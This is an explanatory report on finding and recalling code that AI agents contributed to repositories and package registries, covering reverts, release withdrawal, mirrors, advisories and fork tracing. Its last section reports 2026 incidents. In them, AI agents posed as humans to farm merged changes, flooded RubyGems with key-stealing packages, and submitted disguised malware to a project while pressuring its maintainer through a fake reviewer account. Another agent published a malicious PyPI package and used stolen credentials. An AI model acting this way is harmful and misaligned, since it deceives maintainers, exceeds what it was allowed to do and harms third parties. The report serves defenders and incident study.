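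Deleting the agent's workflow from the main branch leaves it on any old release branch that contains it, so those branches need checking too. GitHub runs the version on whichever branch receives a push, so the workflow will run again if a maintainer pushes a fix to an old release branch months later.

### Instructions for later agents

Some files that agents add contain instructions for other agents. AGENTS.md describes a project's structure, commands and conventions, much like the CLAUDE.md files mentioned earlier, but agents from several companies can read it. A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with instructions for one type of task, and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. According to *@skills* (2026), agents load an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the top of a repository in full with every message, but load the body of a skill only when its description seems to fit the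 task.

Files that instruct AI agents are now common in established projects. In *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan searched 165,281 active GitHub repositories that were at least a year old and had at least 300 commits. By July 2026, 27,717 of them (17%) had at some point contained instructions, skills or definitions of specialised agents. About 81% of the general instruction files ever added were still there in July 2026, although many were only a few months old.

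Suppose the agent in the example had also added an AGENTS.md file with instructions to model every new parser on the one it wrote and to use the time-zone package for dates. On day 150, the owner asks an agent from another company to support a second log format. The new agent reads the file and writes a parser with the same structure. If the first parser fails on incomplete lines, the second may well fail too. The new parser's commit names only the second agent, so a search for the first agent's commits would find the instructions but not the code that came from them.

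Nobody knows how many instructions agents have written themselves. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open question for skills. Agents can write skills. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes a research system in which an agent reads a repository and drafts a set of skills for it. The system records the source of each claim outside the skill, so someone who copies only the skill's folder will not get that record.

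### How skills spread between repositories

The evidence on copying covers all skills, whether people or agents wrote them. Destefanis and colleagues found 3,797,117 SKILL.md files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, nine months after Anthropic introduced the format. Of these files, 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection. Copying seems less common among general instruction files, since few shared a paragraph in the census mentioned earlier, but that census did not count copies of whole files.

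Developers can find skills through skills.sh, a site that lists skills stored on GitHub, and copy them into their projects. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,709 skills in projects to their published originals. About 70% were nearly identical to the original, and 53% had never changed after the project adopted them. Gao and colleagues point out that a person can notice outdated documentation and work around it, whereas an agent may follow it.

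Edits to an original skill usually don't reach its copies. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used Git histories to date 2,193,119 cases of a repository acquiring a skill, and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. In the file-copying study, 47% to 84% of vulnerable copies of code later received a fix. Part of the difference may be because that study counted security fixes, which are a stronger reason to update than ordinary edits.

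One skill, a set of web design guidelines, reached 972 repositories or other adopters through twelve generations of copies. About a third of the recent copies between agents' folders moved a skill from one agent platform to another, and some of those copies still referred to tools that only Claude Code has.

Seddik's method is good at dating copies but poor at finding their source. In a test on 1,534 skills whose installer had recorded the source, it dated 94.6% to within a week but identified the recorded source for only 26.7%. It often picked a large catalogue that held the same skill earlier. These source errors matter less for deciding which repositories to check first. In Seddik's simulation, reviewing the 100 repositories that his model considered most likely to be copied from prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for reviewing the 100 with the most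 stars.

After revoking an agent, an owner who audits instruction files should search every folder, because the files can be anywhere in a repository and some belong to agents the project no longer uses. The owner should check each command and package name in them as carefully as a line in a workflow or manifest. Scripts in skill folders need particular care because an agent runs them with its user's permissions. Deleting a bad instruction stops new sessions on that branch from reading it but does not change the code other agents wrote while it was in force, so the owner also has to review what they merged during that time.

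## Removing code after release

To remove an agent's merged code after release, the owner usually needs a recall, which means finding the code wherever it has spread and getting people to remove or replace it. The owner lists what the agent contributed, reverts it, publishes a clean release, withdraws the bad one, issues an advisory and waits for downstream users to act. The owner controls the first three steps, but the package registry sets the rules for withdrawing a release, and the results of the last two steps depend on downstream users. The evidence on all these steps comes from software in general.

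Suppose the owner of the log library learns on day 95 that an attacker can crash programs by feeding the agent's parser a malformed file. The parser has been available since version 2.4.0, released on day 30.

### Listing what to remove

The searches described earlier produce a list of the agent's commits and pull requests. For a recall, the owner also needs to know which releases contain each change. Git can list every tag and branch whose history includes a given commit, but this list has two kinds of error. It includes releases made after someone deleted the parser, because the old commit is still in their history. It also misses any release branch to which a maintainer cherry-picked the parser, because cherry-picking reapplies a change as a new commit with a new hash. Searching each release for the parser's blob ID finds the cherry-picked copies, unless someone edited the file.

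Any version missing from this list will be missed in the rest of the recall. Version 1.9.3, an update for users of the old series, also received the parser. If the owner overlooks this version, the advisory will not mention it, and those users will conclude that they are safe.

### Reverting the change

A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one by deleting the lines it added and restoring those it removed. If somebody has since edited the same lines, Git stops and reports a conflict for a person to resolve. People make most of the later changes to agents' code, so a revert may also discard human work, such as a maintainer's correction.

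Later code in another file that relies on the reverted part is a worse problem than a conflict, because Git doesn't flag it. Say a maintainer wrote a reporting command on day 60 that calls the parser's function for reading dates. The command and the parser share no lines, so Git reverts the parser without reporting a conflict, and the command stops working. In a compiled language the next build would fail, but in Python the error might not appear until someone runs the command. Before reverting the parser, the owner should search for calls to each of its functions, then decide whether to remove the command too, rewrite it, or keep the date function after a proper review.

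Reverting an ordinary merge undoes the agent's changes but leaves its commits in the main branch's history, which can cause problems months later. If a developer fixes the parser on the agent's old branch and merges that branch again, Git adds only the fix, not the 200 lines it was meant to fix. To restore those lines, the developer has to revert the revert before merging.

A revert also does not undo what the parser did while it was running. If the parser wrote wrong timestamps to a database, they remain wrong after the code is removed.

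The alternative is to rewrite the history so that the parser never appears in it.

| | Revert | Rewritten history |
|---|---|---|
| Current files | No parser | No parser |
| Earlier commits in the project | Still contain the parser | No parser on the branches and tags that the owner rewrites |
| Hashes of later commits | Unchanged | All different |
| Clones and forks | Can take the revert with an ordinary pull | Keep the old history and can bring it back |
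| Pointing others to the fix | The revert has a hash that an advisory can name | No single commit removes the parser |

Rewriting a repository's history makes sense when nobody should be able to read the old content, as with personal data. For a faulty parser, a revert is nearly always better, because most of the harm comes from running the code and people who maintain forks need a commit they can apply.

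### Publishing a clean release

Many projects number their releases so that a new first number warns of incompatible changes. By that convention, a release that removes the parser should be version 3.0.0, since programs that use the parser will break. But a project that accepts any 2.x version would never receive 3.0.0 automatically. Numbering the release 2.4.1 would deliver it to those projects but break the ones that use the parser. The best solution is a 2.4.1 with a reviewed replacement for the parser, if somebody can write one quickly enough.

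Maintainers have to publish a clean release before they withdraw the old one. The documentation for Cargo, the Rust language's package tool, gives an example. A package called foo has versions 1.5.0 and 2.0.0, and another package, bar, needs a version of foo compatible with 1.5. If foo's maintainers withdraw 1.5.0 before publishing 1.5.1, nobody can build bar in a new project, because no suitable version of foo is left.

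On npm, the owner cannot replace the bad file in version 2.4.0, because a published version can never change, and nobody can reuse its number even after the owner removes it. PyPI used to let owners add files to a release of any age, for instance to support a new version of Python. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), the registry ended this in July 2026 to stop attackers with a stolen publishing token from adding malicious files to old, trusted releases. The change seems to affect few projects, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. The rule also limits the damage if an owner forgets to revoke an agent's publishing token, although whoever holds the token could still publish a new version.

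If the agent wrote the workflow that builds the release, the owner should check the workflow before using it for the clean version.

### Withdrawing the bad release

Registries differ in how far an owner can withdraw a release. The table draws on the documentation of npm, PyPI (*Yanking*), RubyGems, Cargo and Go. The deletion rules for crates.io, Rust's registry, come from Bieniek (2025), in *crates.io*.

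| Registry | Withdrawal that leaves the release in place | Deletion by the owner |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Deprecate: the version still installs, with a warning | Within 72 hours if no other package depends on it; later only with no dependants, under 300 downloads in the last week and a single owner |
| PyPI | Yank: installers skip the release unless a project asks for exactly that version | At any time |
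| RubyGems | None | Yank: removes the version from the index and deletes its file |
| crates.io | Yank: new projects cannot select the version, but existing lockfiles still work | Whole packages only, within 72 hours, or later with a single owner, under 500 downloads per month of its existence and no dependants |
| Go module mirror | Retract: the go command stops upgrading to the version | None |

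"Yanking" a release leaves its files available on PyPI and crates.io but deletes them on RubyGems, which can confuse people who publish in more than one language. RubyGems also limits who can yank a release. In April 2024 a package maintainer who posts as rubyFeedback reported, in *Versions published more than 30 days ago cannot be deleted*, that the registry had refused to delete an old version and referred the request to its support team. A RubyGems developer replied that deleting widely used packages can disrupt huge numbers of people, so the staff want to hear about such cases first. By day 95, version 2.4.0 would be 65 days old, so under the 30-day rule its owner would have to ask the support team to delete it.

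On npm, the owner cannot delete version 2.4.0 if even one other package depends on the library. In *PEP 763* (2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, Woodruff and Challande mention an npm package called `everything`, which depended on every public package and so prevented any of them from being deleted.

Go works differently because authors do not upload packages to a registry. The go command fetches code from public repositories through a mirror, which keeps copies so that builds continue to work when a repository disappears. To retract a version, the author publishes a newer one whose go.mod file (Go's manifest) names the bad version. According to the Go developers' description of the feature, the command reads retractions from the highest release. Deleting the repository after a bad release therefore achieves little, since the mirror may keep serving the old version and the owner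 no longer has a repository from which to publish a retraction.

These rules reflect a choice between two harms. Projects with lockfiles keep installing a bad release if it stays available, often without anyone noticing, but their builds fail if it is removed. OpenSSF's *package deletion policies*, a guide for registries, uses a package's age and downloads to estimate roughly how much a deletion would break. Woodruff and Challande collected examples of that breakage on PyPI. The makers of the user interface library PySimpleGUI deleted nearly all its old releases in June 2024, when it had about 25,000 downloads a day. The maintainer of atomicwrites deleted the whole project in 2022 without realising this would remove all its releases, which broke widely used tools such as pytest until administrators restored the project.

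Another of their cases suggests that warnings are not very effective. The owners of codecov, a tool for measuring test coverage, had deprecated their package long before they deleted it in April 2023. Many users were still surprised, because the warnings had appeared only in the logs of automated builds. An npm deprecation notice for version 2.4.0 could easily go unread for the same reason.

Woodruff and Challande withdrew their proposal in September 2025, after participants in the discussion concluded that such a document was not the right place to set PyPI's policy. Project owners can therefore still delete old releases, but yanking is usually the better choice in a recall. Yanking steers new users away from version 2.4.0, and the owner can attach a reason that appears on the release page. Deleting the whole project can make matters worse, because a stranger can then register the name and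 use it to distribute malicious code. Researchers who placed empty packages under some popular deleted names counted nearly 200,000 downloads in three months, according to DevClass' *PyPi repository vulnerable to deleted package hijack, say researchers*.

Registry staff have wider powers than owners and use them mainly against malicious packages. Haught writes in *Update on Malicious Gems Removal* that RubyGems' own systems detect 70–80% of the packages that its staff remove. Staff would probably not remove a package for an honest mistake in its parser, so its owner would have to work within the ordinary rules.

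### Copies in mirrors, caches, images and archives

A package can remain installable after its owner deletes it, which most owners don't expect. *Lock the Ghost* (2026), from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, tested this by publishing a package on PyPI's test server, adding it to a project with the Python installer uv, and then deleting the package. The usual installation command then failed, but uv installed the deleted package from its lockfile without a warning. PyPI had removed the package's entry from the index but left the file on the server, and uv's lockfile contains the direct address of each file. Three other package managers avoided this problem because they check the index each time.

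People still install files from deleted packages. The last genuine version of a package called umap had more than 1,000 downloads in early 2026, about two months after its author deleted it. Most of the other deleted packages that CERT.at checked had only a few downloads, so the number of affected projects may be small.

The files of deleted packages also stay readable. Marshall (2026), in *Admin on Apache Org Exposed for 2.5 Years via Deleted PyPI Package*, used a public table of every PyPI upload to work out the addresses of 678,376 files from 150,868 deleted packages. In them he found 190 passwords and keys that still worked, including one that gave administrator access to the GitHub organisation of Apache, a large open-source foundation. PyPI told him that it erases files from storage only when someone reports personal information in them, and that erasing has limited effect because mirrors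 continuously archive packages.

Other registries have mirrors too. RubyGems notifies several hundred outside services whenever someone publishes a package. According to an old post on npm's blog, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, npm has several thousand mirrors, which take two to three seconds to copy a new package. These services may or may not remove a package after the registry deletes it.

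An attacker has already used the Go mirror to hide malicious code. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, reports on a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a database package that 8,367 others depend on. The attacker published the malicious code and waited for the mirror to cache it. According to heise online's *Typosquatting in the Go ecosystem*, the attacker then pointed the repository's tag at a clean version. Anyone who inspected the repository saw harmless code, while the mirror continued to deliver the backdoor for years. An owner who quietly moves the 2.4.0 tag to a commit without the parser would accidentally create the same mismatch, and people would read clean code on GitHub but install the old code from the mirror.

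Google eventually removed the imitation from the mirror, according to TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online*. As late as April 2024, the Go team's published answers said that the team did not accept removal requests. That sentence was gone from the page by June 2026, but the standard advice to authors is still to publish a new version.

Even registry administrators need several steps to remove a package completely. According to Rust Forge, the Rust teams' handbook, crates.io administrators have to delete the package from the database, the index and the file storage, clear copies from the content delivery network, and then remove the documentation from a separate site.

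Code in container images is harder still to remove. An image is a snapshot of a program and the libraries it needs, packaged to run the same way on any server. An image built with version 2.4.0 contains the parser, and the program starts without contacting the package registry, so yanking or deleting the release has no effect on the image. Its owner must rebuild it with the clean version and replace every running copy, and anyone who built another image on top of it must do the same.

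Archives keep old code on purpose. Software Heritage, the largest public archive of source code, holds more than 20 billion files from over 400 million projects. An archived copy harms nobody unless someone retrieves and runs it, and the archive is very useful for tracing where code went.

### Writing an advisory

An advisory tells downstream users which versions have a problem and which version fixes it. Cargo's documentation recommends an advisory over yanking for most vulnerabilities, because yanking disrupts every user, including those whose programs never reach the faulty code.

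Many registries and tools exchange advisories in a format called OSV, for Open Source Vulnerabilities. The OSV database collects records from more than 20 software ecosystems. Each record describes the affected range as a series of events. An "introduced" event marks where the problem begins and a "fixed" event marks where it ends, and both can refer to version numbers or to Git commits. For the log library, the owner might write:

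| Event | Version | Git commit |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2.4.0 | The commit that merged the parser |
| Fixed | 2.4.1 | The commit that reverted it |

A scanner such as GitHub's Dependabot compares the versions in a project's dependency files with such records. It alerts a project on 2.4.0 but not one on 2.4.1. If nobody knows which commit fixed a problem, the record can use a "last affected" event instead. A record can also list affected versions without any events, as OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) does for the one affected version of a malicious RubyGems package.

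The format is precise, but people often fill it in imprecisely. Lefeuvre and colleagues examined 347 serious vulnerabilities and could use only 204 of the records. In many of the others, the "fixed" event pointed to a large commit for a whole release, so they could not tell which change contained the repair. An owner can avoid this problem without extra effort by reverting the parser in a commit that contains nothing else.

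OSV is also a poor fit for some recalls of agent code, because it covers vulnerabilities and malicious packages. An owner who only distrusts the agent, or who wants the parser removed because of doubts about its licence, may have no flaw to report. The owner can then reach users mainly through release notes, deprecation messages and yank reasons, and scanners do not raise security alerts for these.

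### Following the labels into forks

OSV's own service reads only the repositories named in its records, so it cannot warn the university group, whose fork has commits that never existed in the original library. Lefeuvre and colleagues solve this by applying the same events to all public code, using the commit graph of Software Heritage. The graph stores each commit once, however many repositories contain it, and links it to its parents, so forks on any hosting service become branches of one large history.

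The algorithm starts at the commit that introduced a problem and visits every commit that descends from it. It marks a commit as fixed if that commit contains the fix or has at least one parent that is already fixed, and it marks all the others as affected. In the example, the main line of the library runs from M1 to M3, and the university's fork starts from M2.

| Commit | Parents | Label |
|---|---|---|
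| M1, which merges the parser | An earlier clean commit | Affected |
| M2, an unrelated change | M1 | Affected |
| M3, the revert | M2 | Fixed |
| F1, the fork's first own commit | M2 | Affected |
| F2, another change in the fork | F1 | Affected |
| F3, which merges the library's main line into the fork | F2 and M3 | Fixed |

OSV's service would have no information about F1 and F2. The global version finds them because both descend from M1 but not from M3. If the fork's newest commit is F2, the fork still needs the fix.

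In the case of QEMU and its fork PANDA, described earlier, the introducing commit is e63c3dc and the fixing commit is 03d7712. PANDA's separate history begins at commit 16321d2. The algorithm marks that commit and every later one in PANDA as affected because they descend from e63c3dc but not from 03d7712.

Lefeuvre and colleagues began with 7,162 repositories named in OSV records and found 2.2 million forks with at least one affected commit that the original repository did not have. The forks were on 312 hosting sites, but 97% were on GitHub. In about 1.7 million of them, the newest commit on at least one branch was still marked as affected.

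That total should be reduced substantially, because "affected" means only that the known fix is missing from the fork's history. A fork's maintainers may have repaired the flaw another way or deleted the faulty code years ago. To see how often the label was right, the team narrowed the results to serious vulnerabilities in active forks with more than 100 stars, and dropped any fork that lacked a file the fix had changed. After they removed imprecise records and fixes they could detect automatically, 195 fork-vulnerability pairs remained. One researcher read the code for each pair and judged that 135 (69%) lacked the fix. A single fork accounted for 100 of the 195 pairs, but the share was still 60% without it and the fork with the next most pairs.

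The 69% precision depends on an extra check for cherry-picked fixes. The global search recognised these only if the commit message mentioned the original commit. For the sample, the team also compared patch IDs, which are hashes of the change itself and stay the same wherever it is applied. Without this step, the precision was 41%. It is probably lower still for the 1.7 million forks, since most of them never went through the other filters. Nobody knows how many vulnerable forks the method misses. It can miss one when a developer resolves a merge conflict by discarding the fix, because the algorithm still marks the result as fixed.

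The team then notified the maintainers, except in eight cases where the fork was deprecated or not meant for use. Maintainers replied in 13 of the other 127 cases, confirming the vulnerability in nine and saying it did not apply in four. The maintainers of Sony's kernel for Xperia phones fixed the vulnerability within days. Most who replied acknowledged the problem but lacked the people to deal with it.

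To recall the parser, the owner of the log library could run the same search with the parser's merge as the introduction and the revert as the fix. The search would find the university's fork and any public fork on another site, but not the company's vendored file, which shares no commit with the library. If the owner had rewritten the history, the search could not track the fix, because there would be no revert for a fork to merge.

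### How many users a recall reaches

An invented example shows how the last steps combine. Suppose 1,000 downstream users have the parser. Of these, 600 declare the library as a dependency, and scanners alert 90% of them. The other 400 hold copies that no scanner recognises, and only 5% hear about the problem, perhaps by reading the news. In both groups, 70% of those who hear about it act. The number who remove or replace the parser is:

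$$600\times0.90\times0.70+400\times0.05\times0.70=378+14=392$$

The other 608 still have it.

| | Declare the dependency | Hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | 378 | 14 |
| Alerted but did not act | 162 | 6 |
| Never alerted | 60 | 380 |

The largest group of failures by far is the 380 people who have a copy but never heard about the problem. The next table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

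| Change | Cleaned | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 392 | 608 |
| Alert all dependants instead of 90% | 434 | 566 |
| All who are alerted act, instead of 70% | 560 | 440 |
| Alert 90% of copy holders instead of 5% | 630 | 370 |

The alert rate among copy holders matters most because it has the most room to rise. But raising the share of alerted users who act by one percentage point removes the code for 5.6 more users, compared with 4.2 for the alert rate among dependants and 2.8 for the alert rate among copy holders. An owner who has already found most of the copies should therefore spend the remaining effort on making the fix easy to apply.

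Real rates could be better or worse than the invented ones. Only 3.5% of the copies in the example get cleaned, but at least 47% of the vulnerable copies in the file-copying study eventually received a fix. The assumed 70% who act seems high given how few answers Lefeuvre and colleagues received, though some maintainers may have fixed the problem without replying.

The example also assumes that every user can install the fix without waiting for anyone else. Suppose instead that a user gets the library through another package that requires exactly version 2.4.0. That package's maintainer must first notice the alert and publish an update, and then the user must notice and install it. If each succeeds 63% of the time (90% of 70%), the fix reaches the user in about 40% of cases. If a second package's maintainer must also publish an update, this falls to about 25%.

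### Recalls inside one organisation

In an internal repository, one owner can often carry out the whole recall, because the company can rebuild and redeploy its own services without waiting for users to act. If its build records cover 950 of 1,000 installations and it redeploys all 950, 50 still have the code, compared with 608 in the public example. Improving the list of installations is therefore more useful than improving alerts.

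Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that a company could also run the fork-tracing method on the commits of its private code, which would find internal forks that the build records missed. The company would still need to search for vendored files by blob ID.

Automatic rollback can easily undo an internal recall, because many deployment systems return to the previous image when a new version fails its health checks. If the rebuilt service crashes because it relied on the parser, the system may restore the old image, parser included, within minutes and without anyone's approval. The company should therefore block the old images as soon as the new ones are running properly, and check a few days later which versions its servers are using. Its deployment system can't replace copies already shipped to customers, so for those it needs a clean release and an advisory, as a public project would.

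## What agents left in public repositories and registries in 2026

In 2026, several agents published code that other people had to deal with. An account called Kai Gritun got changes merged into well-known projects. Agents flooded RubyGems with more than 2,000 packages. One agent tried to get malicious code into a small project called myNetwork, and another put a malicious package on PyPI.

Unlike the owner of the log library, nobody at these projects or registries had given the agents access that they could later revoke. The agents behind the RubyGems, myNetwork and PyPI incidents were doing tests or training tasks for AI companies or a government institute. They reached the public services through accounts that anyone can open.

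### Kai Gritun's pull requests

*AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, Gooding's report for the software security company Socket, counted 103 pull requests from an AI agent's account to 95 GitHub repositories. The account opened all of them within two weeks of its creation, about seven a day. Maintainers merged several, including changes to Nx, a build tool, and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, which checks JavaScript code. The account was not disclosed on GitHub as belonging to an AI agent.

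In February, the account emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), it introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent with at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw, a platform for running personal agents. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the account was emailing maintainers to find paid work and used its merged pull requests as proof of competence.

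The email is fairly weak evidence of who wrote the code. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, so whoever ran it had a commercial reason to present it as a capable agent. The pace suggests automation, but a person may have chosen the projects or edited the changes. No AI company seems to have confirmed which model the account used.

Socket considered the activity non-malicious and noted that it had passed human review, according to a copy of the CSO article on longform.social. The company was concerned about "reputation farming", in which an account collects accepted changes so that maintainers will trust its later ones. Nobody is known to have removed the merged changes, and a maintainer who was satisfied with them would have had little reason to. If the changes are still there, each project's releases have passed them on to its users. Apostol adds that the account forked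 many popular repositories, so changes that maintainers rejected may still be public in those forks.

### Two thousand packages on RubyGems

RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May 2026 because newly registered accounts were flooding it with junk packages. The first package dated from 5 May, and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). The article draws on an investigation by researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. Many of the packages fetched public documents from London councils' websites and stored the results in further packages. Some also contained code meant to obtain other users' publishing keys.

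Socket found that many of the GemStuffer packages had "little or no download activity", as quoted in The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026), and RubyGems reported that the campaign had not compromised any existing package. But download counts are an incomplete measure, because a package's code could run on someone else's machine even if no developer chose to install it. The agents ran their code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a separate site, through its automatic process for building documentation for published packages.

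RubyGems removed the packages without knowing who had made them. According to the registry's own account of September, summarised in *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam, 2026), staff deleted more than 500 malicious packages, blocked the accounts responsible, and found no evidence that the attempts to steal keys had succeeded. It is unclear how these removals relate to the more than 2,000 packages that the researchers counted, or when RubyGems removed the rest.

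The campaign continued after the accounts were blocked. RubyGems reopened registration on 16 May, and the researchers attribute five more packages from 26 and 27 May, and another 83 from 18 June, to the same source.

They published that attribution on 11 September, four months after the main wave. The better evidence for it is the similarity to another incident in May, in which other agents turned a German wiki into a message board. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this similarity the most convincing argument because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Part of their evidence was weaker: hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a language model appeared to have written the code. Anyone can put those letters in a package name, and many developers use language models.

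The June packages resemble the wiki agents' activity more closely than the May packages do. In June, the agents retrieved 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. In May, they retrieved different files, mostly from British local government, but in much the same way. For example, 1,397 packages referred to a web service that the wiki agents had also used heavily.

In a statement reported in The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. It said this appeared to have happened during a training run, and did not mention the attempts to obtain keys. RubyGems said it could not determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages.

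The researchers understand from people in the Ruby community that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about its role. Willison sees two possible explanations: OpenAI still could not find the activity in its own logs, or it had found the activity and chosen not to tell the registry. If OpenAI could not find it, that would be a serious problem for anyone trying to trace an agent's work, because the developer's logs are usually the best evidence.

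Copies may remain elsewhere, and Adlam advises Ruby teams to check private mirrors, build caches and container images from around the time of the attack. Scanners can help find some of these copies by using records such as OSV's *MAL-2026-8208* (2026), which lists the package oaigx1767798 as malicious. But OSV published that record on 7 July, eight weeks after the main wave, so a team that scanned its mirror in May would not have seen that warning.

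### The pull request to myNetwork

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks when one of its agents began to target real people. The agent's task was to break into a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

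The most serious case was a pull request to myNetwork, an open-source project on GitHub, that contained a program for installing malware. According to SC Media (2026), the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of a machine in the exercise. It based this on the developer's email domain, which matched a name in the test environment's records.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the pull request and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code to look harmless and pressed the maintainer to merge it, while a second account it had created posted a favourable review. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request,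 so the code never entered the project.

AISI discovered the attempt itself rather than hearing of it from Demir or the maintainer. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the pull request in the agent's activity and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The attribution is much firmer than in the RubyGems case because AISI ran the agent and had its transcripts. AISI itself named the model and is investigating further with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its report contains no separate confirmation from Anthropic.

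Besides the rejected code, SC Media lists several malicious repositories and an issue (a public report of a problem) in another project by the same developer. The issue contained hidden instructions for his coding agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub explaining to other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files. What an agent leaves behind can therefore affect what other agents do even if nobody merges or installs anything, and ending the first agent's run would not have prevented this.

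AISI and GitHub removed the material they could reach and notified the GitHub users involved. They could not remove harmful files that the agent had emailed to two developers, because GitHub cannot delete messages from a person's inbox. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

### An hour on PyPI

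Another agent running Mythos 5 succeeded in publishing malware during a security exercise that the testing company Irregular had built for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the agent that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the agent found a document in the exercise with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It opened a real PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name.

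Early in its written reasoning, the model noted that this would be a real attack if the internet connection were real. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation and never reconsidered. Anthropic attributes the incident mainly to the faulty setup, but also says the model went further than it ideally should have.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after roughly an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected credentials from the company, and the agent used them to get into more of the company's systems. Some of the other 14 may also have been automated scanners, so the number of developers who chose to install the package could be zero.

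Removing the package could not undo any of this, since stolen credentials work until their owner replaces them. PyPI may also still have the file in storage, as it does for other deleted packages, although it may treat malware differently.

Only a separate search connected the package with an agent. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic responded by starting a review of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. By the next day it had found the PyPI case and two other incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the activity themselves.

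There is no real doubt about the attribution, since Anthropic made it from its own transcripts. However, the company did not publish the package's name or upload date. Corgea (2026), a security company, considers a package called anthropickit a highly plausible match and notes that tracking services had listed it as malware weeks before Anthropic's report. If the match is right, defenders knew for weeks that the package was malicious without knowing that an AI agent had made it. Without an upload date, the entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) uses the day of Anthropic's disclosure, so the delay between upload and disclosure calculated from that entry would be zero.

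### How long each step took

The table measures each delay from the date of publication. The June packages on RubyGems have their own row because they arrived after the registry had dealt with the first wave.

| Case | Published | Time until someone noticed a problem | Time until someone publicly tied it to an agent | Time until removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun | Around early February | About two weeks | About two weeks | No known removal |
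| RubyGems, main wave | 11–12 May | About a day | Four months | About two days for over 500 packages; unclear for the rest |
| RubyGems, June packages | 18 June | Unclear | Twelve weeks | Unclear |
| myNetwork | 25–28 July | Three days at most | 7–10 days | Never merged; other leftovers within about ten days |
| PyPI | Between April and 23 July | About an hour | Between one week and four months | About an hour |

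The attribution date for myNetwork is 4 August, when AISI disclosed the incident. The removal time for the main RubyGems wave is based on reports from that week, such as SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*.

The registries removed the packages long before anyone attributed them to agents. RubyGems and PyPI look for spam and malware, and they can delete a package without knowing who wrote it. The myNetwork maintainer likewise closed the pull request without knowing that an agent had sent it. Socket publicly linked Kai Gritun's changes to an agent within weeks, but the code appeared sound and, as far as anyone knows, has not been removed.

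Attributing code to an agent is still useful after the code is removed, because it can lead to the rest of the agent's work. The researchers connected the waves of May and June by comparing the RubyGems packages with the wiki incident. After AISI traced one pull request to its own test, it found the other unsanctioned actions, including some unrelated to myNetwork. A registry that only deletes a package does not find out what the same agent may have left elsewhere.

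Removing packages quickly also gives limited protection on its own. The PyPI package was online for about an hour and still gave an agent access to a company's systems, whereas most of the RubyGems packages probably stayed up longer and seem to have done little harm to users. The harm depended mainly on what the packages did and which automated systems opened them.

### Contributions that nobody noticed

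Something in each of the four cases attracted attention. Kai Gritun emailed a maintainer who worked for a security company. The RubyGems agents published thousands of packages in two days. The myNetwork agent set off a network alarm, and an outsider happened to read the malware it submitted. The PyPI package triggered an automatic malware check. An agent that submitted plausible changes at an ordinary pace, under an ordinary name, would have done none of these things.

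Searches for known agent markers would probably miss such an agent too. Kai Gritun did not disclose on GitHub that it was an agent, and the agent in AISI's test used invented human identities. Most of the studies described earlier would therefore count their pull requests as human work.

The delays in the table are also a poor guide to how long it usually takes to discover an agent's contribution. Suppose agents make 100 undisclosed contributions on the same day, and people discover 50 after ten days and the other 50 after two years. A researcher who looks at the records after six months will find only the first 50 and calculate an average delay of ten days, when the true average is just over a year. Survival studies can correct for lines that have not changed yet because researchers can see those lines, but nobody has a list of the contributions that are still undiscovered.

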